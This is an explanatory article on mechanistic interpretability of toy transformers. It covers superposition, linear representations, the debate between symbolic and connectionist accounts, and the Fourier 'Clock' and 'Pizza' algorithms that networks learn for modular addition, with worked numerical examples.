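# Symbolic Rules and Continuous Codes in Toy Transformers

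## What it means for a network to contain a rule, a code, or both

Symbolic rules and continuous codes are two ways of describing what a neural network has learned. A symbolic rule operates on discrete items according to their positions, regardless of what the items are. For example, "write the last letter first" applies to Q M Z and to any other list of letters. A continuous code represents each item as a vector (a list of real numbers), and a single number in the vector need not mean anything by itself. Neural networks compute with vectors throughout, but after training on a task with exact answers, many behave as if they followed a rule. Researchers who analyzed the internals of some of these networks were able to write down the rule.

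Much of that work uses toy transformers. The transformer is the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A toy transformer is a small one that researchers train from scratch on one narrow task whose correct answers they know exactly, such as reversing a list, filling in a Sudoku grid, or modular addition (addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2). Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies such networks from the inside. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the field's aim as finding out how a model computes its output, which cannot be determined from inputs and outputs alone because two networks with identical behaviour may run quite different computations. In a toy transformer, researchers hope to find a learned algorithm, which is a step-by-step procedure that describes how the trained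 network gets from input to output.

Researchers start with small networks for practical reasons. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) covers only networks of at most two layers, with some standard parts left out, at a time when the language model GPT-3 had 96 layers. An exact task also helps, because anyone who proposes an algorithm for it can work out what the network should do on every input, including where it should fail, and then check.

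### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. In a language model these are words or pieces of words; in a toy task they may be single numbers or letters. The token embedding is a table that supplies a vector for each token. That vector starts off the residual stream, a running vector at each position in the sequence, to which every later part of the network adds its output. In a standard layer the additions come in two steps. If h is the vector before the layer, then

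h′ = h + Attention(h), and the vector after the layer is h′ + MLP(h′).

At any depth, the residual stream equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. This makes the network easier to study, because researchers can separate the sum into its contributions and ask what each one did.

The attention step consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information from one position to another. It computes a "query" vector for the receiving position and a "key" vector for each position it could draw on, then takes the dot product of the query with each key (the sum of the products of matching entries). The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head copies over the weighted sum of the positions' "value" vectors. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one pair of matrices determines where a head draws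 from, and a separate pair determines what it carries across.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that typically expands it to about four times as many dimensions, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons. In the original transformer, this function was the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score per possible output token, and the token with the highest logit is the network's top prediction. A circuit is the set of weights, neurons and attention heads that carries out a learned algorithm or part of one.

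### Local and distributed codes

The easiest code to study would be a local one, with one neuron for each item. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the model's output towards blue things when an experimenter turns it up. Neurons like this exist. In a distributed code, each item is spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many items. Geoffrey Hinton and others were discussing this idea in 1986. Large language models look more like this, because their neurons often respond to several things with no evident connection, which is called polysemanticity.

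A further reason not to expect one number per item in the residual stream is that the architecture doesn't favor any particular set of axes. If we rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the network would give the same outputs from different numbers. Inside an MLP layer, however, the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. This makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons, though they often don't.

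Directions in the space of activations may have meaning even if individual entries don't. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature (roughly, a property of the input that the network keeps track of) has its own direction, and a vector that holds several features is the sum of their vectors. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two words. If "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), then "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). Neither entry of the sum stands for "dogs", but later layers can recover both words with linear operations. Addition loses word order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum. A network that tells them apart must store more information, for instance by multiplying each word's vector with a vector for its position before adding (a tensor product representation).

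It is still unclear how far the hypothesis holds. Barez and colleagues separate a strong version, in which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version that covers only some concepts. They find good support for the weak version and a fair number of counterexamples to the strong one. Networks that learn modular addition compute with waves, which doesn't fit neatly with the simple picture of concepts as directions. The word "feature" also has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and used "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron", which they admitted was slightly circular.

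### Superposition: three features in two dimensions

At most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other. Elhage and colleagues asked whether a network can still store more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement they call superposition. Their toy model compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx, where each column of W is the direction for one feature. It then reconstructs the features as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is an adjustable offset called the bias.

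Three features A, B and C, equally important and equally rare, can be represented by arrows of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The reading for each feature is the dot product of its arrow with the stored point. When only A is on, the readings for B and C are each wrong by −0.5, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. This error is called interference. The calculation below sets the bias to zero.

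| Features on | Stored point | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature on, the ReLU removes the negative interference and the reconstruction is perfect. With two on, the network reconstructs both at half strength, and with all three on, it outputs zero. How well the arrangement works therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each is on one time in twenty, independently of the others, then about 95% of the inputs with any feature on have exactly one on, and the network can represent a third feature with little added error.

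The loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) shows the same thing in general. For inputs with a single active feature i at full strength, the penalty for disturbing another feature j is proportional to ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)². The penalty is zero whenever the dot product is negative and the bias is zero or below. Without the ReLU, it would be the square of the dot product, and a linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature takes up by dividing its squared length by the sum of the squared projections of all features onto its direction. In the triangle, each feature takes up 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, of a dimension, so the three features together fill the two dimensions available.

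Their trained networks arranged features differently as the features became rarer. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network trained on frequent features kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five in a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls it partial representation when some features overlap and others are missing, and full representation when none are missing. In the pentagon, unlike the triangle, neighbouring arrows have a positive dot product, about 0.31, because they are 72 degrees apart. The ReLU alone doesn't remove this overlap, so the networks learned a slightly negative bias that does.

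All this assumes that features occur independently, but words do not. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network to record which of 10,000 common words appear in a chunk of Wikipedia text, using 1,000 dimensions. Interference could help here because "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so the overlap between their directions lets one help reconstruct the other. The twelve months formed a circle, and the same circle appeared when the researchers analysed the month columns of the raw data without a network. A regular shape in a network's activations may therefore reflect which items occur together in the data, and showing that the network calculates with it requires further evidence.

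Superposition and distributed codes are easy to confuse. The code in the "dogs jump" example is distributed because both words use both entries, but it involves no superposition because it has only two features in two dimensions. Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. Polysemantic neurons fit it well, but Barez and colleagues cite work in which such neurons arise even when there are enough neurons to give each feature its own.

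### What is computed, and in what medium

"Symbolic" and "continuous" can describe different aspects of the same network. Suppose a network reverses lists of letters. A symbolic description gives the rule it computes, which is to move the last item to first place, the second-to-last item to second place, and so on, whatever the letters are. The network carries out this rule using vectors and matrices, which are continuous. The rotated network described earlier follows the same rule with entirely different numbers.

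Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, draw the distinction using the vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, and the algorithmic level describes the representations and processes that solve it. They place symbols at the computational level and the vectors of neural networks at the algorithmic one. McCoy, who co-wrote that paper, and colleagues argue in another that symbols also belong in the account of a network's representations and algorithm, so separating the two levels does not end the argument. Whether a network contains the reversal rule depends on the steps inside it. A network could in principle store every short list with its reversal and look up the answer. Its outputs on those lists would fit the rule perfectly, but no step inside it would correspond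 to moving an item from last place to first.

Cognitive scientists have argued about this since the 1980s, mostly with the human mind in view, and three positions have names.

Eliminativism holds that the theory does not need symbols. On this view, a symbolic description is a rough summary that is sometimes useful but often misleading, and the accurate account is in terms of units, weights and activations. McCoy and colleagues trace the position to David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and James McClelland.

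Implementationalism, associated with Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, holds that a network can behave like a symbol system only by running one. On this view, the network's vectors are the hardware, and the symbolic account describes the program running on it.

Limitivism is Paul Smolensky's proposal that networks approach a symbol system in the limit but realise it only approximately in practice. McCoy and colleagues leave open which limit this is. Candidates include endless training, unlimited size, perfect numerical precision and the absence of noise.

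If the list-reversing network gets 99 of 100 lists right, an implementationalist can treat the one error as a fault in the machinery that runs an exact rule. A limitivist would expect such errors to shrink as the network approaches the relevant limit. An eliminativist would take the error as a sign that the rule did not produce the other 99 answers either. The score is compatible with all three readings, so choosing between them requires evidence about the inside of the network.

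### Kinds of evidence, and three senses of coexistence

Researchers get that evidence in three main ways. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. An ablation switches off a component, for instance by setting its output to zero, to measure what the network can no longer do. An intervention changes internal activations to test whether the output changes as predicted. For example, if the network is reversing Q M Z, replacing the stored Z with a U should change the answer from Z M Q to U M Q.

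The same tools are relevant to whether several learned algorithms can exist together in one network. "Together" can mean three easily confused things here.

- Parallel circuits on the same input: in a one-layer network made only of attention heads, a direct path from embedding to logits can raise "Obama" after "Barack" while a head adjusts the same logits on the basis of an earlier word.
- Different circuits for different inputs or stages of training: a network might recall 2 + 2 from memory and work out 47 + 86 by carrying digits, or memorise its training examples at first and acquire a general rule later.
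- Two true descriptions of one process: a mechanical adding machine carries digits, and it also turns gears.

Elhage and colleagues showed in 2021 that the logits of a one-layer network are exactly a sum, with one term for the direct path and one for each head, so both contributions are present on every input. Where circuits run in parallel, ablating one should leave the other's contribution intact. If the network divides its inputs between circuits, ablating one should impair performance on only some inputs. If it changes circuits during training, the effect of the same ablation should depend on when during training researchers perform it. With the adding machine, no ablation could remove the carrying and leave the gears to do the sum, and it would be a mistake to ask what share of the answer each was responsible for.

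## Modular addition: an exact rule computed with waves

Modular addition, written (a + b) mod n, works like adding on a clock face with n numbers. With n = 59, 40 + 30 makes 70, and subtracting 59 leaves 11. On this clock face, 58 is next to 0. But a network receives each number as a separate token, and before training, the vectors for 58 and 0 are no more similar than those for 58 and 31.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with n = 113 and worked out the algorithm it had learned. The network read three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and gave its answer at the equals sign. It had a residual stream of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero.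 The network first memorised its training pairs, but after about 10,000 passes through them it also got nearly all the other pairs right.

### Adding angles

A whole-number frequency f maps the number a to the angle 2πfa/n, or fa/n of a full turn. Adding numbers then becomes adding angles. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so no separate step is needed to subtract n. The algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues call Fourier multiplication, has four steps.

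1. The embedding turns a into cos(2πfa/n) and sin(2πfa/n), and does the same for b, at a handful of frequencies.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. With x and y for the angles of a and b, the identities are cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights combine the results with cos(2πfc/n) and sin(2πfc/n) to give cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n). These last two numbers are constants for each c, so a weighted sum is enough.
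4. The output weights also add up the frequencies, and the total is the logit for c.

The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With f = 3, n = 59, a = 40 and b = 30, the number 40 sits at 120/59 of a turn, which is 2/59 after dropping two whole turns, and 30 sits at 31/59. Their sum is 33/59 of a turn, which is also the position of the candidate 11.

### The evidence in the network

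Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the weights. A Fourier transform splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, and for n = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies. The embedding had sizeable components at only six, and later parts of the network used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The matrix that leads from the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the researchers found that the neurons' activity formed a wave in a + b, as step 2 requires, with a single wave explaining between 93% and 98% of the variance. The formula in step 3, with one adjustable coefficient per frequency, explained 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million logits.

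A good fit can still miss what the network relies on, so they also changed the network and measured its loss on the pairs left out of training.

| Change | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' activity | 5.27 |

Without its ten directions, the network did worse than guessing uniformly among the 113 answers, which gives a loss of 4.73. Removing any one of the five frequencies also raised the loss substantially. Removing everything except the ten directions slightly improved performance, but it should have hurt if the network had been using a second method at other frequencies.

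Four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned the same algorithm but used different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Removing the key frequencies again pushed the loss above chance level in all four networks.

### Why one frequency is not enough

In principle, one frequency is enough. If n is prime, each number gets its own point on the circle, and the right answer always has the highest logit. But its margin over the nearest wrong answers is small. With n = 59, they are 1/59 of a turn from the right answer, so the margin is 1 − cos(2π/59), or about 0.006.

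The wrong answer that comes that close depends on the frequency. At frequency 3 it is the candidate 20 away from the right answer, because 3 × 20 = 60, which is one more than 59. At frequency 17 it is 7 away, and at frequency 44 it is 4 away. The table shows the sum of the three waves for 40 + 30.

| Candidate | Distance from 11 | f = 3 | f = 17 | f = 44 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
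| 12 | 1 | 0.95 | −0.24 | −0.03 | 0.69 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.86 |
| 18 | 7 | −0.62 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 31 | 20 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 1.94 |
| 35 | 24 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 1.85 |
| 40 | 29 | −0.99 | −0.62 | −0.70 | −2.30 |

A cosine is the same for a distance d and for 59 − d, so there are 29 distinct distances to check. The highest wrong sum is 1.94, at distance 20, which is 1.06 below the correct answer's sum of 3. Only distances 4 and 24 come near it, and no other sum is above 1.4. Frequencies 3 and 17 alone would leave a lead of 0.14, because both waves are high at distance 21, where the third wave is low.

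The lead matters because the network's arithmetic is approximate. The network chooses the answer with the highest logit, so even visibly imperfect waves give exactly 11 as long as each logit is off by less than half the lead. That limit is 0.003 with one frequency and 0.53 with three.

Training also rewards a larger lead directly, because the softmax turns differences between logits into ratios of probabilities. If each wave has a height of 10, three frequencies make the right answer about 42,000 times as probable as its closest rival, while one frequency makes it only 1.06 times as probable. A single wave would have to be nearly 190 times as tall to match the three, and weight decay penalizes large weights. Nanda and colleagues give the same explanation for their network. At a distance of 8 from the right answer, the wave of frequency 14 is at 0.998, but the wave of frequency 35 is at −0.990.

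The circuits for different frequencies run in parallel on the same input, which is the first of the three senses of coexistence. This is a mild case, since the circuits all run the same algorithm and differ only in the frequency f.

### What a single neuron does

Step 2 multiplies waves in a by waves in b, but neither a weighted sum nor a ReLU multiplies its inputs together. Nanda and colleagues traced much of the multiplication to the attention heads, which scale the vectors they copy by weights that depend on the inputs. Two of the model's four heads computed products this way, one at frequency 35 and one at 52. The other two heads' attention weights cancelled out, so together they passed on a sum of the waves in a and b. No head multiplied the waves at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, so those products must have arisen in the MLP layer. Products of sines and cosines at a single frequency fitted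 the outputs of 433 of the 512 neurons well, and replacing those neurons with these formulas raised the loss by only 3%. The researchers did not explain how a ReLU neuron computes a product.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, looked at the neurons before the ReLU and found something simpler. In their "simple neuron model", the input to a first-layer neuron is one wave in a plus one wave in b, at the same frequency:

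cos(2πf(a − s)/n) + cos(2πf(b − t)/n)

The shifts s and t differ from neuron to neuron. The neuron's output weight for candidate c is proportional to cos(2πf(c − s − t)/n), so a neuron that responds most strongly to a = s and b = t has its largest output weight at c = s + t. The neurons receive sums and the ReLU creates the products, which corrects the 2023 account of where the products come from. The correction does not invalidate the earlier fits, because they were made to the neurons' outputs.

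He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, provide the algebra for a neuron that squares its input, which is easier to handle than a ReLU. Let A be the angle 2πfa/n + φ and B the angle 2πfb/n + φ, where φ is the neuron's phase. Then

(cos A + cos B)² = cos²A + cos²B + 2 cos A cos B,

and the last term equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). The first part of this is a wave in a + b with phase 2φ. If the output weights also follow a wave with phase 2φ, multiplying out gives the neuron's contribution to the logit of c:

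½ cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n) + ¼ cos(2πf(2a − c)/n) + ¼ cos(2πf(2b − c)/n) + terms that still contain φ.

One neuron alone therefore doesn't reliably indicate the answer. But if many neurons share a frequency and their phases cover the circle evenly, the terms with φ cancel and the rest add up. Two false peaks remain, at c = 2a and c = 2b, each half as high as the true one when a and b differ. This fits He and colleagues' proof that the whole network approximates a "flawed indicator function" of the right answer.

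Their trained network had the properties that the cancellation requires, even though it used ReLUs. It had 512 neurons and learned addition mod 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency, its output phase was twice its input phase, and within a frequency the phases were spread almost uniformly. The code is strongly distributed, because the wave in a + b exists only in the sum over a cluster of neurons, each of which contributes a distorted version of it.

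McCracken and colleagues tested the simple neuron model much more widely, on plain MLPs and two kinds of transformer, Clock and Pizza, which earlier work had treated as running different algorithms. For n = 59 they trained 500 networks of each type at several widths. Neurons in narrow networks often had a weaker second frequency mixed in, which faded as the networks grew wider. They also replaced neurons with fitted waves and checked whether the network still answered every test pair correctly. In MLPs of up to four layers, this worked in every layer across a large range of training settings. In transformers, sums of single waves were enough only for the first layer. Deeper layers also needed terms for waves in a + b, because they received such waves from earlier layers.

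*Assign and Add* (2026), a study of compositional arithmetic, reports a similar neuron in a model that performs a more complex task. The neuron is in the second layer, and its input nearly matches the theoretical pattern for frequency 11. This shows that the circuit can form in such a model, but a single neuron is little evidence about the rest of the layer.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

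McCracken and colleagues then proposed that all these networks follow one abstract algorithm, modeled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder.

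The theorem works because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to use, so McCracken and colleagues introduced approximate cosets, whose members are close together on a frequency's circle. At frequency 3 with n = 59, a step of 20 moves a number 1/59 of a turn. A neuron centred on 11 therefore responds most to 11, then to 31 and 50, then to 51 and 30, with the response weakening at each step until the ReLU sets it to zero.

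The worked example shows how such sets could single out an answer. If each frequency's set contains the candidates where its wave is above 0.5, then each of the three sets contains 19 of the 59 candidates, and 11 is the only candidate in all three. The network adds up the waves and never applies such a strict test, which is one reason for the word "approximate".

It is unclear how much the theorem explains. McCracken and colleagues had expected networks to learn exact cosets when n has factors. Instead, the networks often learned just one frequency that fitted a factor of n, alongside others that did not, and neurons of both kinds behaved alike. Networks trained with n = 66 did show some bias towards frequencies that give exact cosets. But the definition of an approximate coset is broad. McCracken and colleagues note in their proof that any neuron with a wave-shaped input satisfies it, so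 the evidence for approximate cosets is largely the same as the evidence for waves. The theorem does add a reason why several crude filters can together identify one number.

It also suggests how many filters to expect. A number n has at most about log n factors, and McCracken and colleagues argue that the number of frequencies grows in the same way. They model the logits as a sum of m waves of equal height with randomly chosen frequencies. If

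m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then with probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every rival by more than δm. With ρ = ½ and δ ≈ 0.16, the condition reduces to m > ln n. That is 4.1 for n = 59 and only twice as much for n = 3,481, the square of 59. In trained networks with n up to several thousand, the count of frequencies followed a logarithmic curve closely.

This is weaker than a claim that a network needs log n frequencies, because it gives a number that is enough when frequencies are drawn at random. The derivation is also heuristic and relies on an approximation that the paper calls "quite bad" for candidates far from the peak. The three frequencies in the example already give a lead of 35% of the maximum, and McCracken and colleagues found a few trained networks with a single frequency, at the edge of the range of training settings. MLPs with one hidden layer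 and no trainable embedding, by contrast, learn every available frequency. He and colleagues trained a network of this type, and its neurons covered all 11. Adding an embedding or a second layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues write that they do not know why.

### Why training arrives at circles

The architecture has no built-in circles, so the geometry must come from the task and the training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the statistics of the data. When a is fixed and b runs from 0 to n − 1, the correct answers are the list of b values shifted cyclically by a. Shifting a wave gives another wave of the same frequency, whereas most other patterns become a different mixture of waves. The main terms in the weight updates are built from such shifts, so each frequency grows or shrinks almost independently of the others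 during training.

For the squared activation, He and colleagues prove that the frequencies inside a neuron compete and that the random starting weights determine which one the neuron ends up with. A frequency has the advantage if it starts out large and its output phase is already close to twice its input phase, and it then grows exponentially faster than the rest. This explains why Nanda and colleagues found different frequencies when they changed only the random start.

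In earlier work, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied the best possible network rather than how training reaches it. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, they asked which network of limited weight size gives the right answer the largest lead over the wrong ones when adding k numbers mod n. For a one-hidden-layer network that raises its inputs to the power k, each neuron in the best solution uses one frequency and the network as a whole uses every frequency, provided it has at least 2²ᵏ⁻²(n − 1) neurons. For two numbers mod 59, this minimum is 232. The result agrees with the networks that learn every frequency, but doesn't explain why transformers have been found to use only a handful.

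Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, propose an explanation for why the network uses so few dimensions. Classifiers often push their classes as far apart as possible, which takes 96 dimensions for 97 classes, whereas a circle takes two. Spreading the classes out lowers the loss by an amount that stays bounded however many classes there are, but the weight size it requires grows in proportion to their number, so even weak weight decay favours the circle. In their account, the output weights form a plane first. The gradients that reach the embeddings then lie in that plane, and weight decay shrinks the components of the embeddings outside it. However, the theory starts from the observation that the output weights occupy a single plane, and the transformer of Nanda and colleagues used five. The theory may explain the circle within each plane, but it doesn't explain the number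 of planes.

Networks also form circles less reliably than these theories might suggest. In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) restricted a small network to two-dimensional embeddings with n = 17 and trained it from 100 random starts at each of several levels of weight decay. Depending on the level, between 0 and 18 of the 100 runs produced circles. Many of the others produced grids, often with defects. The circles generalised better. Muşat reproduced both shapes by simulating particles that attract and repel each other, and strengthening a force that aligns the sums of pairs raised the number of circles from 0 to 56 in 100.

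*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) gives a stricter limit for one ReLU neuron trained alone without weight decay. From some starting points, the neuron becomes permanently inactive with its weights spread equally over all frequencies, so for n = 59 each of the 29 frequencies would hold about 3%. In an appendix drafted by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol and edited by Memana, a neuron stays active but memorises a single pair. These starting points have a positive probability, so training does not force a neuron onto one frequency. However, a lone neuron can't solve the task, and the result does not establish what happens in a wide network, where other neurons change the gradients.

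### Where the discreteness is

The task is discrete, with n possible input tokens and n possible answers. The final step is also discrete, because the network gives the answer with the highest logit, however small its lead. The frequencies are discrete too. A wave must return to its starting value after n steps, or it would break between n − 1 and 0, so its frequency f must be a whole number. For n = 59 there are 29 distinct frequencies, since f and 59 − f give the same cosine, and we can partly describe a trained network by listing the ones it uses.

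Everything between the tokens and the final choice is continuous. The angles, the heights of the waves and the phases of the neurons can take any value, and small changes to them don't change the answer. No neuron stands for 11. The closest thing to a representation of 11 is a set of positions, one on each circle, and those positions also give 31 almost two thirds of the right answer's score. The procedure is still as general as a rule, because the same rotation works for every a and b, including pairs that were not in the training data. The frequencies are generally whole numbers, but in some networks with more neurons than the task requires, McCracken and colleagues found a few neurons with waves at half of a whole-number frequency.

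## Clock and Pizza: do two algorithms share one network?

The circuits for different frequencies in a modular addition network all run the same algorithm, but Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) claimed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change in architecture can lead a network to add by a different algorithm, and that one network can run several algorithms in parallel. Later researchers treated the result as a counterexample to universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar data learn similar circuits.

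Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition mod 59. Model B was a standard transformer. In Model A, they fixed the attention so that each position always drew equally on both numbers. Model A could therefore add the two embeddings but could not use attention to multiply them. They considered this multiplication crucial to the algorithm Nanda and colleagues found. Both models still arranged the numbers in circles and answered every pair correctly.

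### Adding angles or averaging points

Let w stand for 2πf/n, so that the number a sits at the angle wa on the circle for frequency f. Clock is Zhong and colleagues' name for the Fourier algorithm of the previous section, which multiplies waves to obtain the summed angle w(a + b). Its logit for candidate c is

cos(w(a + b − c)).

Pizza begins with the same circle but takes the midpoint between a and b, which is

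cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The second factor is a direction, at half the angle the network needs. The first factor sets the distance from the centre, which shrinks as a and b move apart on the circle. When this factor is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network can find the answer by identifying the closest line. The areas closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

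The network still has to double the angle. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The two agree at every multiple of 45 degrees and differ by at most 0.17 in between. Two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and this also makes it irrelevant which side of the centre the midpoint is on. The resulting logit is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

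The formulas differ only in the factor in front. On a 12-hour dial, with f = 1, it has this effect:

| Pair | Sum | Midpoint | Clock logit of the sum | Pizza logit of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | on the rim, at 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | towards 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 12 and 4 | 4 | towards 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 7 and 9 | 4 | towards 8 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | at the centre | 1 | 0 |
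| 2 and 8 | 10 | at the centre | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre although their sums differ, so Pizza gives every candidate a logit of zero. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the factor for the worst pairs is only 0.027.

### What separated the two networks

Zhong and colleagues devised two metrics to tell the algorithms apart. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. It is the average cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings. Pizza depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so its two gradients are identical. In Clock's formula, the angle between the gradients is w(a − b), and their cosine similarity averages to zero over all pairs. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%.

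Both scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Model A's fixed attention passes on little besides the sum of the embeddings, so its architecture nearly guarantees a high score. Model B's score is well above zero, which suggests that the model isn't a clean example of Clock.

Distance irrelevance uses only the logits of the right answers. It is the standard deviation of these logits among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference almost completely determines the logit, as Pizza's formula predicts. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. An ideal Clock has no score, because every right answer would have the same logit and the ratio would be zero divided by zero. A high value shows that Pizza's pattern is weak, but it comes from variation among pairs with the same difference,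 which Clock doesn't predict either.

The more direct evidence comes from a procedure that Zhong and colleagues call circle isolation. They reduced the embeddings to two principal components (the directions along which a set of vectors varies most), which left a single circle, and compared the resulting logits with both formulas. For each of Model A's three main circles, Pizza explained about 99% of the variance in all the logits and Clock about 75%. Clock would score high even if the network followed only Pizza, because over all inputs each formula explains 8/π², or about 81%, of the other's variance. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, measured the same 0.81 on artificial logits and concluded that explained variance alone can't distinguish the two. Pizza's 99% is still good evidence, since Pizza would explain only about 81% of the variance if the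 network followed Clock.

Zhong and colleagues also traced Pizza through the weights of a simpler network, which adds the two embeddings and passes the sum through two ReLU layers. The network stayed at 100% accuracy without the second ReLU. Nearly every neuron contributed to only one circle. For the first circle, 44 neurons in the first layer received a mixture of the midpoint's two coordinates. The researchers added up the formulas for all 44, weighted by the network's own output weights, and the sum closely matched a wave at twice the midpoint's angle.

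### Circles that cover for each other

With only one circle, Model A answered 32.8% of the pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b. With the first six principal components, which form three circles, it reached 91.4%. Elsewhere, Zhong and colleagues give 99.7% for the three main circles, and they don't explain the discrepancy. Model B reached 100% with six components, and its accuracy after isolation didn't depend on the difference between a and b.

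Model A's main circles had frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the same as in the previous section's example. The table gives Pizza's factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| for each.

| Difference between a and b | f = 3 | f = 17 | f = 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 26 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

Numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another, so at least one circle still gives Pizza a usable signal. Both algorithms need several frequencies to increase the correct answer's lead over wrong ones, but Pizza also needs them to make up for pairs that a single circle can't handle.

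Each main circle also had an "accompanying" circle with twice its frequency. Doubling the frequency brings opposite numbers together. On the 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 both move to position 2, and 2 and 8 both move to position 4. The midpoints are then far from the centre, and reversing their direction gives 8 and 10, the correct sums. In general, an accompanying circle adds

−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

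to the logit of c, where w belongs to the main circle. This is strongest for opposite pairs. When a equals b, it counts against the right answer, but the main circle is at full strength there. The formula explained more than 97% of the variance in the logits from each accompanying circle.

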